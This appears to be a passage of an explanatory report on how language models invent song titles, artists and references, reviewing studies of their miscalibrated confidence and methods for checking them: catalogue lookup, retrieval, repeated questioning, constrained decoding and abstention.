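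| Catalogue | Titles outside it | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.6–2.7% | 0.118–0.210 | 0.035–0.061 |
| Local businesses (Yelp) | 11.6–38.7% | 0.066–0.224 | 0.104–0.294 |
| Toys (Amazon) | 49.3–61.0% | 0.238–0.588 | 0.311–0.551 |

Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 for every model and catalogue, while the share of titles that were in the catalogue ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. As a result, all four models were underconfident about films but 24 to 43 points overconfident about toys. The share of Mistral's toys that were listed fell from 52.1% for users with popular tastes to 28.2% for those with obscure ones, but its confidence hardly changed.

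According to Ravikumar, the question elicited a rating of the recommendation's quality, not the probability that the item exists in the catalogue. A toy that suits a child could therefore be rated highly even if it was invented. Two further tests on Yelp give this some support. When the prompt referred to the catalogue, Llama's average confidence rose from 75.4 to 85.6, and Claude's fell from 67.2 to 53.0. The wording of the question clearly affects the number, but the new prompt also changed the recommendations, and Claude's confidence fell even though more of the businesses it recommended were in the catalogue.

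Filtering by confidence was almost useless. Discarding the least confident recommendations lowered the share of unlisted titles by at most 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 of 48 tests it raised the share.

A title outside the catalogue isn't necessarily invented, because a real toy may be missing from Amazon's data. The rates also depend on how a program matches titles. Ravikumar used a language model as the judge and checked it against 201 human decisions, which put the overall rate for toys between 41.5% and 60.7%. The gap between films and toys is far too large for matching errors to explain. Ravikumar suggests that film titles appear often in training data and most toy names rarely. If so, models should invent titles more often when recommending obscure recordings than when recommending famous songs, but state similar confidence in both.

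### Whether the wording matches the uncertainty

Most answers contain no number, so readers judge confidence from words such as "probably". Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a way to compare this wording with how often a model would contradict itself:

confidence = 1 − (repeated answers that contradict the claim / all repeated answers)

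faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over all claims

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. In practice, a language model stands in for the reader. If five of six runs name someone other than Joe Marsh, confidence in the name is 0.17. "Joe Marsh recorded this song", with a decisiveness of 0.95, would then have a faithfulness of 0.22. "It may have been Joe Marsh, but I'm not sure", with a decisiveness of 0.30, would have a faithfulness of 0.87. Oddly, a run that answers "I don't know" raises the measured confidence, because it contradicts nothing.

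Yona and colleagues report that current leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 when all levels of confidence are weighted equally. They describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is true of a model that always sounds certain, but one that always sounded 50% sure would score 0.75, and its wording would be just as uninformative. The typical scores are below 0.75, so they are even less impressive than they look.

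*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, which found that models favour helpful, decisive answers and rarely hedge. It also cites a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues, in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their own explanations, whether the explanations were good or bad.

Yona and colleagues prefer hedging to abstention because a model can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones well enough. They distinguish this ability from calibration. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate, cutting errors to 5% by abstaining meant losing 52% of the correct answers. Hedging keeps those answers and can apply to a single detail. For example, an explanation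 could describe a song's story plainly and add that the date is uncertain.

Developers can train models to hedge in this way. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes further training on answers whose hedges match how often the model's sampled answers agree, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* reports that the method improved hedging. Yona and colleagues warn that fixed training examples can go out of date. If an example teaches a model to say "I don't know" about a song it has since learned, the model will express doubt that it doesn't have. Another difficulty is that readers differ widely in how much doubt they infer from the same hedge, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports.

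Hedging that matches a model's uncertainty can't warn readers about an error the model makes every time. Llama wrongly named Miley Cyrus as the writer of "The Climb", and its samples agreed almost perfectly, so by this standard it was right to state the claim without hedging.

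## How to check a reference and prevent false ones

A model can repeat the same error in every sample, so the most reliable checks use evidence from outside the model. For a title or an artist, that evidence is usually a catalogue.

### Looking names up in a catalogue

*Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube Music uses Google's Gemini to recommend artists that a listener hasn't heard. Gemini goes through the listener's whole history, sorts it into groups of similar music, proposes new artists for each group and writes a reason for each artist. It does this in advance, so the app only has to fetch the stored names and reasons.

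Some of the proposed artists, such as "Gavin DeBardeleben", did not exist. Some invented names, such as "Chhet Sokun" and "Touch Sokhen", plausibly combined real Khmer syllables. Spelling can't distinguish these names from those of real but obscure artists, so the system drops any name that doesn't match an entry in a database of real people and things. It then removes artists the listener has already played and reasons that break the platform's content rules.

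A matching name doesn't show that the reason for a recommendation is true. If Gemini recommended Big Bill Broonzy to a Beatles fan by falsely claiming that he wrote "Yellow Submarine", a lookup would still find his name. In testing, Gemini also sometimes recommended film directors and screenwriters, who could have entries of their own, so a lookup should also check whether the entry is for a musician.

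Liu and colleagues looked for made-up reasons while developing the prompt. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored samples from 1 to 5 on how well each group held together and how well the new artists suited it. When a score was low, it also explained the problem and suggested better artists. Common faults included made-up reasons and a mixture of languages within a group. Liu and colleagues revised the prompt to prevent these faults, for example by adding an instruction to sort artists by language first. The share of groups with acceptable recommendations rose from 64.8% to 74.4%. These figures are based on the second model's ratings of how well the artists suited the group, so a suitable artist could score well despite a false reason. The researchers describe no step that compares each finished reason with a source.

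This gap matters because the reasons influence what people play. In a two-week experiment, listeners who received Gemini's artists and reasons engaged with the recommendations 22.4% more than those who received standard ones such as "For Fans of" a named artist. Turning off only Gemini's reasons removed most of the gain, while turning off only its extra artists made no clear difference.

The result of a lookup also depends on what counts as a match. Ravikumar compared several matching rules on recommended titles that he had checked by hand. Exact matching found only 49.6% of the titles that were in the catalogues, because a model may write "Se7en" where the entry reads "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en)". A common looser rule gives a perfect score whenever one title contains all the words of the other, so an entry called "Blues" would match "Package Delivery Blues". On a sample of toys, this rule matched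 93.8% of the titles to a catalogue entry, though only 48.9% were in the catalogue.

Requiring two signs that a reference is invented reduces false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a *Lancet* study of references in biomedical papers. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated only if its identifying number led to a record that didn't match and its title was missing from major scholarly databases. They found 4,046 such references, and the share of papers containing one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. For an old blues record, the identifying number could be the master number the record company gave the recording.

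A system can also look up a request before answering, to work out what the user means. *Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the streaming service NetEase Cloud Music. For the request "Africa", which could mean the song by Toto or the continent, the system looks up each possible meaning and gives the model details such as each entry's type and popularity. On a set of deliberately difficult requests, lookup alone reduced wrong identifications from 17.4% to 13.4%. Adding instructions on how to weigh the evidence, and fixed rules against common mistakes, reduced them to 9.6%. Most of the original errors were blank results, so the fall in wrong names was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

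### Giving the model a source to read

A catalogue entry rarely explains a song, so another approach is retrieval, in which a program finds text on the subject and adds it to the prompt. *MUST-RAG* (Kwon, Doh and Nam, 2025) retrieves from 31,000 Wikipedia pages about music, split into overlapping passages of up to 128 tokens. A keyword search ranks the passages against the user's question, and the model receives the top eight along with the question. The decoding method stays the same, but the passages can make the right name much more probable.

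To test the system, Kwon, Doh and Nam (2025) wrote *ArtistMus*, a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about 500 artists from 163 countries. Half are factual, such as what vocal range the Swedish singer Robyn has, and half are contextual, such as how her approach to music changed while she was writing the album *Honey*. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers repeated the test with 144,000 pages and a second step in which another model picks out the most relevant passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

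| Model | Factual: no text | Factual: retrieved text | Factual: with second step | Contextual: no text | Contextual: retrieved text | Contextual: with second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4 | 86.6 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0 | 85.4 | 92.2 | 84.8 | 85.6 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.0 | 84.8 | 91.8 | 85.8 | 90.0 | 91.8 |

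Retrieval more than doubled the factual accuracy of the two small models, but it helped much less with contextual questions, on which Gemini did slightly worse with retrieval. Kwon and colleagues conclude that models already reason well enough and mainly lack facts. However, a model without the text has no passage to reason about, so scores of 85% or more suggest that the right option was often the most plausible one, as when ChatGPT guessed a song's theme from its title.

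Many of the remaining factual errors came from the search. In the first study, Llama answered about 82% of factual questions correctly with retrieved passages, but 97.8% when the researchers gave it the right passage directly. When the search matched meaning instead of keywords, its accuracy was at most 58.2%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that keywords worked better because the questions depend on the names of artists and albums. The same would apply to questions about song titles.

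Retrieval helps much less when the database doesn't cover the question. On questions drawn from *The Grove Dictionary*, a specialist music reference work, Llama's accuracy rose only from 35.8% to 40.8%. On the 100 questions about people, it fell from 36% to 33%, though that drop could be chance.

Neither study included questions about songs that don't exist. The researchers wrote the ArtistMus questions from the same Wikipedia pages as the database, so the database always contained the answer. For an invented title, the search would still return its eight best passages, perhaps about the named artist or a song with similar words. The model would have to detect that none of them mentioned the title. The source can also be wrong or out of date, like the 2019 news article that misled Carnegie Mellon's library chatbot.

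Some systems broaden a search that finds too little. When NetEase's system found nothing for slow 1960s rock in Mongolian by female singers, it dropped the requirements for decade, language, tempo and female singers and returned 20 tracks of Mongolian-flavoured rock. Wang and colleagues argue that this is more useful than an empty playlist. But someone who asks what a particular song means needs that song, and using a similar one could lead to a false explanation.

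### Asking the model again

If no source is available, a program can question the model about its own answer. ConFactCheck, the method in *Consistency Is the Key*, does this for one detail at a time:

1. A program picks out the "key facts" in the answer, mainly names, dates and numbers.
2. A small model writes a question about each one, with that fact as the answer.
3. The original model, or a different one, answers the questions.
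4. A judge model compares each new answer with the original fact. A mismatch counts as an error.
5. If the two match, the program looks at the five most probable tokens for the new answer. If their probabilities are too nearly equal, the fact still counts as an error.

For example, a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked which years Argentina won, it answers 1978, 1986 and 2022. The years don't match, so the program marks them as an error but accepts "Argentina".

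The researchers compared greedy decoding with beam search, using a beam width of five, to generate the new answers. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the check finds errors.

| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B, greedy | Llama 3.1 8B, beam | Qwen2.5 7B, greedy | Qwen2.5 7B, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ Open (general questions) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA (questions with several steps) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
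| WebQA (short factual questions) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| WikiBio (biographies) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Beam search did better by 0.01 to 0.05 on all three sets of questions but made no difference on biographies. The researchers suggest that it helps because it considers several possible answers before choosing one.

These scores look better than they are, because a detector that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of answers that are wrong. The advantage over guessing can be small. On NQ Open, 65% of the answers from the smallest model in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were wrong, and ConFactCheck scored 0.69. Choosing key facts to check also made little difference. When the researchers tested randomly chosen words instead of names and dates, no score fell by more than 0.02, and one rose.

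The check can also reject an answer for a detail the user didn't ask about. One answer correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but said it was built in 1952, rather than between 1871 and 1888. ConFactCheck marked the answer as false, although the benchmark counted it as right. This strictness would be useful for explanations of songs, as long as the user could see which detail failed the check.

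*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) introduces a simpler test for invented books and papers. The researchers had several models each list 1,000 titles on computer science topics, then searched the web for each title. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%. The researchers then asked the same model who wrote each work, in three separate sessions, and had it estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. The idea comes from police interviews, in which separate witnesses are more likely to contradict each other on an open question than on one that invites a "yes".

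The authorship questions scored 0.878 at separating GPT-4's real titles from its invented ones, where 0.5 is chance. Asking directly whether the work existed did about as well with GPT-4, but worse with ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model.

The test fails when a false title is close to a real one. GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and all three times attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test can also reject a real work if the model recognises the title but can't give the authors.

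A user could adapt the procedure to a song:

1. Open a new chat, so that the model can't copy its earlier answer.
2. Ask who first recorded the song, without suggesting a name.
3. Repeat this in at least two more new chats, with sampling on. Greedy decoding would almost always give the same answer.
4. Compare the names. If two answers agree and the third differs, only one of the three possible pairs matches, an overlap of 33%.
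5. Ask separately for other details, such as the year, the record label and the opening line.

Nobody appears to have tested this version, and it is probably weaker than the original, because a model is more likely to repeat one famous singer's name by chance than an invented list of four authors. The word "first" matters because several artists may have recorded the song, as with "Key to the Highway". Asking for details such as the label and opening line makes an invented answer more likely to vary. Using a different model for some of the questions would also help, since models seldom share the same consistent error.

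### Restricting the decoder to real names

A developer can prevent the decoder from writing any name outside a catalogue. De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020) did this in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* with GENRE, a model that reads a passage and writes the title of the Wikipedia page that a marked name refers to. They stored about six million page titles in a prefix tree, which branches wherever titles diverge. One branch after "Big", for example, leads to "Bill" and then "Broonzy". GENRE decodes with beam search, and at each step it can choose only tokens that continue a title in the tree.

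Limiting GENRE to Wikipedia titles helped, though it still chose the wrong page in many cases. Its average score on six test sets rose from 79.6 out of 100 without the restriction to 85.1 with it, and to 88.8 with a short list of candidates for each name. Every title it produced under these limits belonged to a real page, so the remaining errors included real titles matched to the wrong names.

The way a program applies the restriction can determine which name it outputs. In the earlier example of Joe and Ella, suppose the catalogue lists only Joe Marsh and Ella Reed, and "I don't know" is a third permitted answer. After "Joe", the only permitted surname is "Marsh". If the program rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, the probability of "Marsh" rises from 0.40 to 1.

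| Answer | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Marsh | 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 | 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 |
| Ella Reed | 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315 | 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 |
| "I don't know" | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With rescaling, beam search returns Joe Marsh instead of Ella Reed, because Marsh gains the probability of two other Joes who aren't in the catalogue. Greedy decoding returns Joe Marsh either way. De Cao and colleagues got better results without rescaling. If the developer hadn't included "I don't know" among the permitted answers, the decoder would have to name someone every time. If the real singer were missing from the catalogue, no decoder could give the right name.

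The restriction can apply to only part of an explanation. GENRE can also copy a text and add links to Wikipedia pages, with the tree limiting only the page titles. An explanation of a song could use the same method for its title and artist, but the catalogue would have to list them in pairs. Separate lists would allow any real title with any real artist, much as the newspapers' reading list credited Brit Bennett with *Hurricane Season*. Even with pairs, a list of names could not check the explanation of the song's meaning, which would still be free text.

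### Rewarding "I don't know"

If scoring rules deducted points for wrong answers, a model would be encouraged to abstain when unsure, but it would also withhold some correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about who recorded a song. It is 90% sure of 50 answers, 60% sure of 30 and 20% sure of 20, and is right exactly that often.

| Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
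|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| 50% | 63 | 17 | 20 |
| 75% | 45 | 5 | 50 |

Requiring 50% confidence prevents 16 errors but loses four correct answers. Raising the requirement to 75% prevents 12 more errors but loses another 18 correct answers. A user looking for a forgotten song might accept a doubtful name they can check, while a newspaper would probably prefer no name.

The calculation assumes that the model's confidence is accurate, but it wasn't in Ravikumar's test, where filtering by stated confidence hardly helped. The filter's threshold would keep a chosen share, such as 90%, of the titles known to be in the catalogue. This limits the loss of real titles but doesn't guarantee that the filter removes false ones.

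Changing the prompt to refer to the catalogue had a larger effect. The share of unlisted local businesses fell from 12.9% to 1.5% for Llama and from 14.4% to 8.9% for Claude. This was a single test on one catalogue, but the change is easy enough to try before any retraining.

Agrawal and colleagues filtered references by how well a model's answers agreed. A stricter filter left fewer invented references but discarded more real ones. It would probably discard real references to obscure songs most often, because a model is least likely to recall their details consistently.

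### "Package Delivery Blues" through the checks

MxD's *Chatbot Blues* prints ChatGPT's original answer to Lev. The checks would apply to it as follows.

| Check | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Big Bill Broonzy | He was a real blues musician | That he recorded this song |
| Look up the title with his name | No entry in the discographies, which is strong evidence against the song | That no unlisted recording exists |
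| Retrieve text about the song | Pages about Broonzy that never mention the title | That the song does not exist |
| Ask in new chats who recorded it | Different singers, a sign of invention | That the song is real, if every answer is Broonzy |
| Restrict the decoder to real pairs of title and artist | Nothing about this song, though ChatGPT could not have suggested it | That the song suggested instead is about deliveries |
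| Allow "I don't know" | That the model has no answer it is willing to give | Whether the song exists |

When a model uses retrieval, a search for Broonzy and drivers could find "Too Many Drivers", which he did record, and the model might use facts about that song to support the false title. The user should therefore check that the page names "Package Delivery Blues".

ConFactCheck would probably test the title and the artist but not the story about a struggling delivery driver. The sentence that tells it contains no name, date or number, so the program might find no key fact to test. Asking "Who recorded 'Package Delivery Blues'?" also presupposes that the song exists. Asking which Broonzy song is about a delivery driver would be better, because the model would then have to produce the title again.

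A recording of the song, or a record label or session log that names it, would overturn the result of Lev's search. Even then, the story about the driver would need to be checked against the lyrics.
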